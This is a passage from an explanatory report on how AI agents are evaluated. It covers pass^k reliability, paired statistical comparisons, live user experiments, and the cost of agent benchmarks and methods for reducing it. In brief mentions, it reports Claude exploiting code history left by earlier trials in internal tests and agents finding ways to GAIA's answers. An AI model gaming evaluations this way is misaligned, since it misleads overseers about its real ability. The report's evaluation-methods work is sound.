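$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k \approx \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

Here $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ trials from $m$. Suppose the airline agent succeeds in four out of five trials of a task. There are ten ways to choose three of the five trials, and four of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate would give 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

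In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If it had been equally likely to solve every task, those figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

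Extra trials can't make up for having too few tasks. Let $p_i$ be the agent's chance of success on task $i$. If the $N$ tasks in the test are a random sample of the work the agent will do, and it attempts each one $k$ times, the standard error of its success rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{k}\right)}$$

For the agent in the middle row of the table, 100 tasks with one trial each give a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. Running five trials per task reduces it to 3.0, but even an unlimited number would leave it at 2.5, because a different set of 100 tasks might be easier or harder. Adding trials also multiplies the cost of the test.

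Trials must also be independent. Anthropic recommends starting each one in a clean environment, because leftover files or a shortage of memory can make several trials fail together. In some internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the code history left by earlier trials. Anthropic also says that a task is probably broken if a leading model fails it in all of 100 trials.

### How reliable agents have become

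pass^k covers only whether an agent keeps succeeding under the same conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define reliability more broadly. Their project is part of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), and it uses twelve measures in four groups:

| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Run each task five times and compare outcomes, actions and costs |
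| Robustness | Does it cope with small disturbances? | Reword the instructions, change data formats and make some tool calls fail |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it has probably failed? | Ask how confident it is after each run and compare this with the result |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how seriously? | Have an LLM judge look for violations |

The overall score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

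The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on GAIA and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much more than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models handled failed tool calls well but were more sensitive to rewording. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

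In late November 2026, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* showed accuracy ranging from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest models included, were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The tracker did not yet cover later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

These figures use a corrected formula for outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of its trials on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. An agent that approves the same refund in three trials out of five scores 0.04, and one that approves it every time scores 1. The original formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, however uneven they were. The researchers also blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers.

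An agent that always fails also gets a perfect consistency score. The least accurate agent on the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen. Rabanser and colleagues chose this deliberately to measure reliability separately from ability, but it makes the finding harder to interpret. A weak agent starts with a fairly high reliability score and has less room to improve. Between the bottom agent and the top-ranked one, accuracy rises from 17% to 75%, closing 70% of the gap to a perfect score, while reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.87, closing 58%. By that comparison, reliability still lags, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

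### Three ways to compare two versions

Suppose the airline has written a new prompt and wants to know whether to use it. It has three ways to compare the old and new versions:

| Comparison | What the airline does | What it learns that separate scores don't show |
|---|---|---|
| Paired tasks | Runs both versions on the same tasks | Which tasks each version gains or loses, and often whether a small gap is real |
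| Pairwise preference | Asks a judge or person to choose between two runs of a task | Which run is better when both get the same grade |
| Live experiment | Assigns real customers to a version at random | Whether the new prompt changes what happens to customers |

### Paired comparison on 100 tasks

Suppose the old version passes 71 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 79. The totals alone can't show how strong the evidence is, because that depends on how many tasks the versions disagreed about. Here are two ways to get the same totals:

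| | Many disagreements | Few disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 65 | 70 |
| Only the old version passes ($b$) | 6 | 1 |
| Only the new version passes ($c$) | 14 | 9 |
| Both fail | 15 | 20 |
| Gain | 8 points | 8 points |
| 95% interval | −0.6 to 16.6 | 2.0 to 14.0 |
| p-value | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Tasks that both versions pass or both fail contribute nothing to the gap. With $n$ tasks, the gain and its standard error are

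$$d = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

With many disagreements, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side of the gain. The p-value comes from the exact McNemar test. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would happen about 12% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would happen only about 2% of the time, so the same 8-point gain is much stronger evidence with that split.

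If the airline had tested the versions on two different sets of 100 tasks, the standard error would have been 6.1 points. Pairing helps because both versions attempt the same easy and hard tasks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of language models on ordinary question sets and found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. The reduction could be different for agents.

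Kotawala also gives a formula for the number of tasks needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of $\delta$ at the usual 5% threshold, an evaluator needs about

$$N = \frac{7.85\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two versions' scores on a task. With many disagreements, the airline would need about 240 tasks. It would need more if the tasks came in groups, such as twenty requests that all depend on the same refund rule, because those tasks are likely to pass or fail together.

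The list of tasks on which the two versions disagree can be useful even when the overall gain is uncertain. If all six tasks that only the new version failed involve unaccompanied children, the airline has something specific to investigate. But disagreements also happen by chance. An agent with a 75% chance of success on every task, run twice on 100 tasks, would get different results on about 37 of them. Running both versions several more times on the six tasks would show whether the new version is really worse at them.

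### Leaderboard differences that may be luck

Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, applied paired tests to HAL's public records. They asked whether the data justify paying more for an agent with a higher score. For each of seven benchmarks, they drew an accuracy-cost frontier, which keeps only the runs that no cheaper run equals or beats. Each step along the frontier buys a higher score for more money. In 27 of the 35 steps, the test couldn't distinguish the two runs' accuracy:

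| Benchmark | Tasks | Unresolved steps | Smallest gap the test could ever detect | Gap needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 0 of 4 | 2.0 points | 6.6 points |
| GAIA | 165 | 7 of 9 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| SciCode | 65 | 2 of 2 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| τ-bench (airline) | 50 | 6 of 6 | 12.0 | 30.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 3 of 4 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
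| CORE-Bench | 45 | 7 of 8 | 13.3 | 24.9 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 of 2 | 18.2 | 22.8 |

The smallest detectable gap follows from the coin-toss argument. Five disagreements that all favour one agent give a p-value of $2 \times 0.5^5$, or 0.06, and six give 0.03. An agent therefore has to solve at least six more tasks than its rival, which is 12 points on a 50-task benchmark. On AssistantBench, the best and worst runs were 15.2 points apart, so no pair could pass the test.

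On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the top-scoring run cost $170.78. Another run cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer of the 48 tasks, a gap of 14.6 percentage points. After correcting for the large number of comparisons, Srinivasan and Menzies couldn't rule out that the two were equally accurate.

That doesn't make them equal. The leader may well be much better, and a buyer who assumed otherwise could lose a lot of accuracy to save money. The researchers could say with reasonable confidence that the difference was under 10 points for only 4.8% of the pairs on this benchmark. Neighbours on a frontier also tend to have similar scores, which partly explains the high share of unresolved steps. It therefore makes sense to run a larger test of the cheaper agent before paying five times as much.

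### Choosing between two runs

When both versions of an agent issue the correct refund, an outcome check gives them the same score. A judge model or a person who reads both runs might still prefer the one that tells the customer when the money will arrive. Comparing runs this way is most useful for open-ended work, such as travel plans and research reports, where no single result is correct.

An LLM judge that rates each run separately may miss such differences. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training agents on open-ended tasks, reports that the ratings of good runs tend to bunch so closely that the judge's randomness determines which run scores higher. Its method instead has the judge compare runs two at a time in a knockout tournament.

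Preferences also have weaknesses. If the judge chooses the new version in 60 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 50% to 70%, so the result could be luck. The number of wins doesn't measure how much better the new version is or whether either version is good enough. For example, both may have opened the booking before verifying the customer's identity. Biases in LLM judges, such as preferring longer runs, can also affect their choices.

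People may prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one. A customer with a non-refundable ticket would probably rather hear that a refund is coming than read a correct refusal. If the airline asked customers to choose between the two replies, it could end up selecting the agent that breaks its policy.

### Experiments with real users

A live experiment can show whether a new version helps people, as long as access to it is assigned at random. METR studied AI coding tools this way in early 2025. It asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, 246 in all, and randomly allowed or banned AI on each one. The developers expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). A benchmark score could not have revealed this slowdown, because it depended on how people worked with the tools.

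METR began a second experiment in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report the results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first study | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include no change, but the larger problem was which developers and tasks were included. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have deterred people. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task took.

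Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up is probably larger than they measured, but call their data very weak evidence of its size. An alternative design would assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. The experiment would also need more people to detect the same effect.

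Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with researchers who weren't yet using coding agents, 400 of whom got free access to Claude Code for two months. After six months, they had started 14% more projects than a control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Researchers who had adopted coding agents by choice did produce more than those who hadn't, but that difference may partly reflect who chooses to adopt them, which is why random assignment matters. The experiment doesn't measure the full effect of having an agent, because 35% of the control group also used AI for data analysis, compared with 42% of those given access.

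Six months may be too short to see an effect on papers, and slow feedback is a common problem in live experiments. Even when results arrive at once, detecting small improvements takes many users. The airline would need about 25,000 customers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 81% in the share of requests its agent resolves. At 500 requests a day, that would take more than three months. Detecting a rise to 85% would take only about 900 customers for each version.

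An airline that compares two versions of an agent only by satisfaction scores could choose the worse one. Customers who hear that a refund is on its way may rate the agent highly that day, then complain two weeks later when no money has arrived. The airline should also count completed refunds, repeat calls and policy breaches.

Testing on real customers also exposes them to the new version's mistakes. The airline can limit the damage by testing in simulation first, starting with a small share of customers, and requiring staff to approve large refunds. A small trial can still miss rare errors. If the agent cancels the wrong booking once in 2,000 conversations, there is a 61% chance that the error won't occur in the first 1,000.

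### Why a difference doesn't identify its cause

Suppose the new prompt raises the success rate by 8 points. It tells the agent to verify identity first, but it is also longer and explains the refund tool more clearly. Random assignment shows that the new prompt as a whole caused the improvement, but any of these changes could be responsible.

Comparing transcripts can suggest an explanation, but it is easy to pick the wrong one. Bjarnason and colleagues found that even runs of an identical agent usually differ within the first 1% of their text, so the first difference between an old run and a new run may have nothing to do with the new prompt. ArenaFlow prompts its judge to name the steps that decided each comparison, but the judge's answer is an opinion and doesn't test whether those steps changed the result.

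To separate the effects of the prompt changes, the airline could test them in every combination. For the identity rule and the clearer tool description, that means four versions: neither change, each one alone, and both. This would also show whether the changes work better together than separately.

Testing a single step requires replaying the run from that point, as DoVer does with failed runs. To test the third call, the airline could use the same agent and starting state for both versions. It would make the old version's call and let the agent finish the task 50 times, then do the same with the new version's call. If the success rates differ by more than chance would explain, the call affects the outcome. The same call might make no difference in another conversation, so the airline would have to repeat the test on other tasks before crediting the whole gain to it.

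## What agent evaluations cost and how the cost is cut

To test whether one call changed the outcome, the airline would have to run the same task to completion 100 times, 50 for each version. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that agents cost between $0.08 and $32 a task on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, so 100 runs could cost anywhere from $8 to $3,200. Most of that range comes from the price of the model and the design of the harness.

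The cost of evaluating an agent includes running it, building the tasks and the environment, grading the runs, and checking that the grades are right.

### A worked bill

Suppose the airline has 100 refund tasks and runs its agent five times on each, at $2 a trial. The 500 trials cost $1,000. Each trial has 30 steps of equal length and produces a transcript of 200,000 tokens. An LLM judge costs $3 per million tokens read, and its verdicts are so short that their cost is negligible. Reading every transcript once means reading 100 million tokens, which costs $300.

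Judging each step separately is much more expensive if the judge has to see everything that came before. It reads a thirtieth of the transcript for the first step, two-thirtieths for the next, and all of it for the last. For a transcript of length $L$ with $n$ equal steps, the total is

$$L\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{2}{n}+\dots+\frac{n}{n}\right)=\frac{n+1}{2}\,L$$

With 30 steps, the judge reads 3.1 million tokens, 15.5 times the length of the transcript. That costs $9.30 per trial and $4,650 in all, more than four times the cost of running the agent.

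Caching reduces this cost because many providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, each trial costs $0.60 for new text and $0.87 for repeated text, and the total falls to $735.

The cost of running the agent grows in the same way, because the harness resends the conversation with every call. Without caching, doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the cost, so failed runs in which the agent gets stuck in a loop are expensive.

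Human work can cost more than all of this. Terminal-Bench 2 spent an average of three hours reviewing each task. If experts cost $60 an hour, the same level of review would cost the airline $18,000 for its 100 tasks before it ran anything. If an expert needs an hour to skim a novel-length transcript, labelling 50 of them to calibrate the judge costs another $3,000.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
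| Reviewing the tasks | 3 hours for each of 100 tasks | $18,000, once |
| Running the agent | 500 trials at $2 | $1,000 |
| Judging each transcript once | 100 million tokens | $300 |
| Judging every step with all earlier context | 1.55 billion tokens | $4,650 |
| The same with caching | Repeated text at a tenth of the price | $735 |
| Expert labels | 50 transcripts at an hour each | $3,000 |

The airline can reuse its tasks, so if it tests 20 versions of the agent, the review works out at $900 a version, about the same as running the trials.

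Some evaluations also need people to attempt the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates agents by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by the estimated time a human expert takes to complete each one. RE-Bench, another METR benchmark, compares agents on machine-learning research with results from 71 attempts by human experts, each lasting up to eight hours.

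### How HAL spent $40,000

The public cost records for Princeton's HAL are unusually complete. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a trial, which is close to the $2 assumed for the airline. The trials used 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 each.

HAL is a single evaluation harness for many agents and benchmarks. Before HAL, setting up just one benchmark could take someone a week. To use HAL, an agent's developer supplies a function that takes a task and returns a response. HAL then starts hundreds of virtual machines, runs tasks on them in parallel, logs every model call, and adds up the cost. This shortened an evaluation from weeks to hours.

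Kapoor and colleagues also had to maintain the system. For example, several agents' harnesses broke when OpenAI removed a setting from its interface. Running so many trials at once also meant that providers' usage limits sometimes delayed the agents, so HAL's timings are a poor guide to how fast the agents would be in normal use.

The average cost of testing an agent ranged from $13 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, to over $450 on Online Mind2Web, which uses live websites. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. They used prices from September 2025, when Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

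Ndzomga later collected the costs of 242 HAL runs, which came to about $46,000:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median run | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| SciCode | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| GAIA | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

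The most expensive run on each benchmark cost between 5 and 20 times the median, so a budget based on a typical agent could be far too low for a leading one. The GAIA maximum doesn't account for any savings from caching.

### Prices in 2026

The OpenHands Index records what it costs to run recent models in one harness, OpenHands, on five benchmarks. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, give its figures for June 2026:

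| Benchmark | Tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 (writing software libraries) | 54 | $64 | $300 | $674 |
| GAIA | 165 | $297 | $122 | $1,305 |
| SWT-bench (writing tests) | 500 | $810 | $460 | $735 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $935 | $760 | $715 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 |

Each of the three models is the cheapest to run on at least one benchmark. Claude 5 cost more than ten times as much as GPT-5.5 on GAIA, but slightly less on SWE-bench Verified. Models use very different numbers of tokens on the same tasks, so a model's price per token is a poor guide to what a test will cost.

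These prices cover one trial per task. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of each version. At the June prices, those 18 runs would cost between $13,000 and $17,000. Detecting a 1-point gain would take 72 runs in total and cost at least $51,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that repeating all of HAL's trials eight times, to measure reliability as pass^k does, would cost about $320,000.

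Some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars because the agent has to train models or run experiments. In MLE-bench, an agent works on each of 75 machine-learning competitions for 24 hours. That takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor and costs about $5,500, including the charges for o1-preview, an older OpenAI model.

In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, and a judge checks the results against 8,316 criteria. Running an agent based on o1 cost about $8,000. Grading cost $1,320 with the small o3-mini model as the judge, but would have cost about $16,600 with o1. OpenAI made a cheaper version that grades the code without running it. This halves the cost of running the agent and reduces grading to $10 a paper, but it doesn't test whether the experiments work.

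High prices also limit who can check developers' claims. A university group may be able to afford one run of an expensive benchmark but not the repeats needed to trust the result. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* recommends publishing full results in a shared format, so that other groups don't have to pay for the same runs.

### How the harness changes the bill

On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness cost $171 and scored 42%, while Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use harness cost $1,577 and scored 40%. The two agents use different models as well as different harnesses, so the cost gap can't be attributed to the harness alone.

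The best harness also depends on the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A developer who tested every model in one harness could therefore choose the wrong model.

Harnesses built for one benchmark are usually more accurate than a general one. With the same models, they scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The general harness was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons across three benchmarks, but much less accurate. A score from a specialised harness may be a poor predictor of how the model would do in a customer's own software.

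Exgentic's tests, which cost about $22,000, found a 33-fold range of costs between agent configurations on identical tasks.

### Cost as part of the score

An agent can often score higher when more money is spent running it, for example by answering the same question five times and submitting the most common answer. A higher score may therefore reflect a larger budget rather than a better design, so Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) treat cost as a confounder in *AstaBench*, a set of more than 2,400 scientific research problems. Only three of the ten other sets of benchmarks they compared in August 2025 took cost into account.

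HAL's accuracy-cost frontier is stricter than the one Srinivasan and Menzies used, because it allows for mixing agents. Suppose one agent solves 50% of tasks at $1 each and another solves 70% at $3. Sending half the tasks to each would solve 60% at an average of $2. A third agent that solves 57% at $2 is therefore not on HAL's frontier, even though no cheaper single agent matches it. The airline might still prefer the third agent, because mixing would mean knowingly giving half its customers the agent that solves only 50%.

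The most expensive agent was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven, partly because a model that cheap can be on the frontier without high accuracy. An agent on the frontier may therefore still fail too often to be useful.

Prices also change. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release, so identical runs before and after the cut would have very different costs. Bragg and colleagues' toolkit avoids this by applying frozen prices to each run's logged model usage, which would give both o3 runs the same cost. But the published figure may no longer match what a buyer would pay, so a leaderboard should keep the token counts and let readers apply current prices.

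Comparing token counts avoids prices but treats a small model's tokens as equal to a large model's. Claude Opus 4.1 was on HAL's token frontier for three of eight benchmarks, but on its dollar frontier for only one.

### Choosing a token budget

An agent's score can also depend on how long it may keep working. Let $s_A(x)$ be agent $A$'s score when it can spend $x$ dollars. A single published score is one point on this curve, and two agents' curves can cross:

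| | Score at $1 a task | Score at $5 a task |
|---|---|---|
| Old airline agent | 75% | 75% |
| New airline agent | 60% | 85% |

The old agent performs better with the small budget, and the new one performs better with the large budget. Both results are correct, but publishing only one would mislead some readers.

METR (2026) describes two common ways to reduce such a curve to one number. An evaluator can raise the budget until the score stops improving and report that score, but this method gives no clear answer if the score keeps rising. The evaluator can also choose a target score $\bar{s}$ and report the smallest budget that reaches it, $s_A^{-1}(\bar{s})$. With a target of 80%, this budget is between $1 and $5 for the new agent if its score rises steadily, but the old agent has no such budget because it never reaches the target.

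More spending doesn't always improve results. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting left accuracy the same or lowered it in 21 of them. This comparison covers only one setting on 2025 models, so it doesn't show that giving an agent more time or more attempts would also fail to help.

METR has also compared agents' spending with the cost of human work, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It gave each of six models up to $10,000 to improve on an already fast version. By that estimate, a model that spent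 the full $10,000 would need a speed-up of about 4% to match people on cost. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

### Running fewer tasks

The simplest saving is to drop tasks that reveal little about which agent is better. If every agent passes a task, or every agent fails it, the task can't separate them. Ndzomga keeps only those that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. The reasoning comes from item response theory, which test designers use to choose exam questions. If agents pass a task with probability $p$, the information it gives about their ability is

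$$I = p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when half the agents pass, 0.21 at either end of Ndzomga's range, and only 0.02 when 98% pass.

Ndzomga tested the rule on Terminal-Bench and seven HAL benchmarks, using some agents' results to choose tasks and then predicting how other agents would rank on the full benchmark. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of the eight benchmarks. The median saving ranged from about $10 per agent on τ-bench to $189 on Online Mind2Web. SciCode had only four tasks in the range, too few for the rule to work.

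On the other seven benchmarks, the correlation between the predicted and full rankings was between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means identical order. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the full score includes the chosen tasks. But the choice of tasks also mattered, since random subsets of the same size sometimes did much worse, with a correlation as low as 0.54 on Online Mind2Web. Choosing the hardest tasks was worse on average than choosing at random.

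The scores themselves were much harder to predict. For agents with an unfamiliar harness, even the best selection method for each benchmark explained an average of only 65% of the variation in full-benchmark scores. A 60% score on the selected tasks therefore shouldn't be compared directly with another agent's 60% on the whole benchmark.

Savings can be far larger for ordinary question sets than for agent benchmarks. Researchers have cut the computing costs of question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 with little change in the rankings, while Ndzomga's method cuts agent tests by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Agent benchmarks often start with only 50 or 100 tasks, so fewer can be removed.

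### Stopping runs early

EarlyEval keeps every task but stops some runs before they finish. In one 45-step run, an agent fixing a file-path bug made its only change to the source code at step 23. It spent the rest of the run testing a fix that was already correct.

To recognise such cases, Shi, Sun and colleagues trained two small statistical models on more than 21,000 runs with known results, one to estimate the chance of success and the other the chance of failure. The models use the text of the run and signs such as repeated actions, error messages and the number of edits. On SWE-bench Verified, they also compare the agent's work with the reference solution. After each step, EarlyEval stops the run if either estimate passes a threshold, such as 95%, and records the predicted result. The models take less than a thousandth of a second per step, whereas an LLM judge would add a charge at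 every step.

Shi, Sun and colleagues tested each agent with models trained only on other agents' runs. For Terminal-Bench, they also ran separate tests that removed every training run with the same model or the same harness:

| Test | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average change in an agent's score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.0% | 32.7% | 1.1 points | 0.991 |
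| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar model | 25.4% | 42.7% | 2.1 | 0.959 |
| Terminal-Bench, unfamiliar harness | 17.7% | 29.2% | 2.0 | 0.994 |
| Toolathlon | 23.0% | 44.1% | 0.9 | 0.994 |

Token savings are larger than step savings because the agent has the most text to reread in the last steps of a run. The rank correlations for Terminal-Bench and Toolathlon come from a version that predicts only failure, because predictions of success were unreliable on those two benchmarks.

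The changes in score are small partly because the researchers picked, for each benchmark, the lowest threshold that kept the average change to about 2 points. Someone testing a new agent has to choose a threshold without knowing the true scores. On SWE-bench Verified, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.75 would save 63% of the steps but shift scores by an average of 4.1 points.

The errors also seem to lower the strongest agents' scores more than most. On Terminal-Bench with unfamiliar models, the top three lost an average of 3.1 points, compared with 2.0 points across all 37 agents. They also lost more than average in the other three tests. A likely reason is that strong agents sometimes recover from positions in which earlier agents failed. Developers using EarlyEval could therefore underestimate an improvement in recovery, which is one of the abilities they most want to measure.

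EarlyEval is meant for comparing versions during development, and the paper recommends complete runs for published scores. Stopping early also removes the end of the transcript. If the airline stopped a run once success looked certain, it wouldn't know whether the agent would have told the customer the wrong refund amount.

### Shortening the transcript

Other methods reduce the cost of grading. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, describe LiteTrajEval, a system used at Huawei that shortens a transcript before an LLM judge reads it:

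1. A language model studies the outputs of past runs and writes rules for recognising warnings and errors. This happens once for each type of work.
2. When a new run arrives, code applies the rules, shortens long tool results, and replaces repeated text with a reference to where it first appeared.
3. If the transcript is still over 50,000 characters, code trims it further. Ordinary steps lose text first, and steps with errors keep the most.
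4. A judge reads the shortened transcript once and reports what went wrong and where.

Phan and colleagues compared LiteTrajEval with AgentRx, which makes several model calls for each run. On 73 failed runs, with GPT-5-mini as the judge in both systems, LiteTrajEval cost $0.42 and took 31 minutes, while AgentRx cost $2.46 and took about four and a half hours. LiteTrajEval was also better at locating failures. On general tasks, it placed 83% of failures within three steps of where people had marked them, compared with 45% for AgentRx. On τ-bench's retail tasks, it placed 82% within three steps, compared with 59% for AgentRx. These percentages cover only runs in which the system reported a problem.

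Every run in the test had failed, so these results don't show how often LiteTrajEval would raise a false alarm. It also missed some failures that began with the customer, such as incorrect information or a missing confirmation.

The rules alone found a problem in only 31% of the failed retail runs, because serious mistakes often produce no error message. In one case, a customer wanted to cancel only a garden hose, but the agent cancelled the whole order, and the tool worked normally. The judge caught this mistake in the shortened run, but the same design could remove the passenger's name from a booking result and hide that an airline agent had opened a stranger's booking.

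Judging the airline's 500 transcripts would cost about $19 instead of $300, assuming four characters per token, but each transcript would be compressed to a sixteenth of its length. Phan and colleagues didn't test such heavy compression, because their longest transcript was only about seven times the limit.

### Reviewing a run in stages

*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines early stopping with more selective grading. Before the run, a language model drafts several sets of milestones from the task description, and DynSTEER keeps the milestones that appear in most of the sets. For the airline, these milestones might include verifying identity and cancelling the booking. When the agent reaches a milestone, DynSTEER reviews the steps that led to it.

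DynSTEER starts its review with free checks by code. If the score is low or uncertain, an LLM judge reviews later stages, and a more thorough judge can examine a particular weakness such as safety or tool use. DynSTEER stops the run if the agent takes a forbidden action, keeps doing poor work, or goes 16 observations without getting closer to a milestone.

In tests with four models, DynSTEER would have saved 17.7% of steps on ToolSandbox and 8.4% on SWE-bench Pro, with roughly one call to an LLM judge for every 5 to 10 agent steps. These savings were calculated by replaying recorded runs and marking where DynSTEER would have stopped them. The SWE-bench Pro result covers only 39 tasks, because software failures removed 61 of the original 100.

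DynSTEER changes the results much more than EarlyEval does. On ToolSandbox, the models' scores fell by 5 to 9 points, and one of the six pairs of models changed order. On SWE-bench Pro, two pairs changed order. The wider gaps between models, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues present as an advantage, are useful only if they reflect real differences in quality.

In one example, an agent setting a reminder called the wrong tool, tried again several times and eventually succeeded. ToolSandbox gave the run full marks, while DynSTEER gave one stage 0.27 out of 1, low enough to trigger a stop. An evaluator might reasonably mark the run down for its mistakes, but stopping it would have prevented the agent from succeeding.

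For the airline, saving 17.7% of steps would cut the $1,000 running cost by about $177. If the staged reviews together read each transcript about once, they would cost about $300. DynSTEER could be good value compared with judging every step, but it would cost more than running the agent and checking the database.

### New agents and rare failures

Task subsets and EarlyEval both rely on the behaviour of past agents. If a new model can solve nearly all the tasks that half of its predecessors failed, the selected tasks no longer separate the best agents, and the harder tasks that might do so are missing from the test. Ndzomga recommends occasional full runs to check the rankings, and a new selection after a large jump in ability. Task selection also requires initial results from five to ten agents.

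Ndzomga's evidence on new agents is fairly good, because the rankings held up for unfamiliar harnesses and for agents that joined Terminal-Bench over three and a half months. That is still a short test, since developers might use the rule for a year. EarlyEval's success predictions were less reliable for unfamiliar harnesses than for unfamiliar models. On Terminal-Bench, at the best thresholds, 69% of them were correct for unfamiliar harnesses, compared with 83% for unfamiliar models.

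DynSTEER doesn't learn from past agents, so a new model's differences from them are less of a problem. However, it assumes that an agent is stuck if it makes no visible progress for a fixed period, when the agent might only be gathering information.

Rare failures are harder to protect against, because a reduced test can rank agents well and still miss them. Suppose the airline agent opens the wrong booking once in 500 trials on average. The full test of 500 trials has a 63% chance of including at least one such failure. Keeping 42 of the 100 tasks, a typical reduction for Ndzomga's method, leaves 210 trials and a 34% chance. The chance could be lower still, because the method deliberately drops tasks that agents nearly always pass, and a failure that occurs only on those tasks would never appear in the smaller test.

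The combined savings may also be smaller than the separate figures suggest. Running 42% of the tasks and saving 26% of the steps on each would reduce the airline's running cost from $1,000 to about $310. But EarlyEval might save less on tasks that about half of agents pass, because their results are probably the hardest to predict early.

The airline could use the smaller test for everyday changes and the full one before a release. It could also keep every task that involves a serious risk in the smaller test, whatever the task's pass rate. Code can check the order of calls in every complete transcript for almost nothing, so there is little reason to check only a sample for simple rules such as verifying identity first.

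### Costs and blind spots compared

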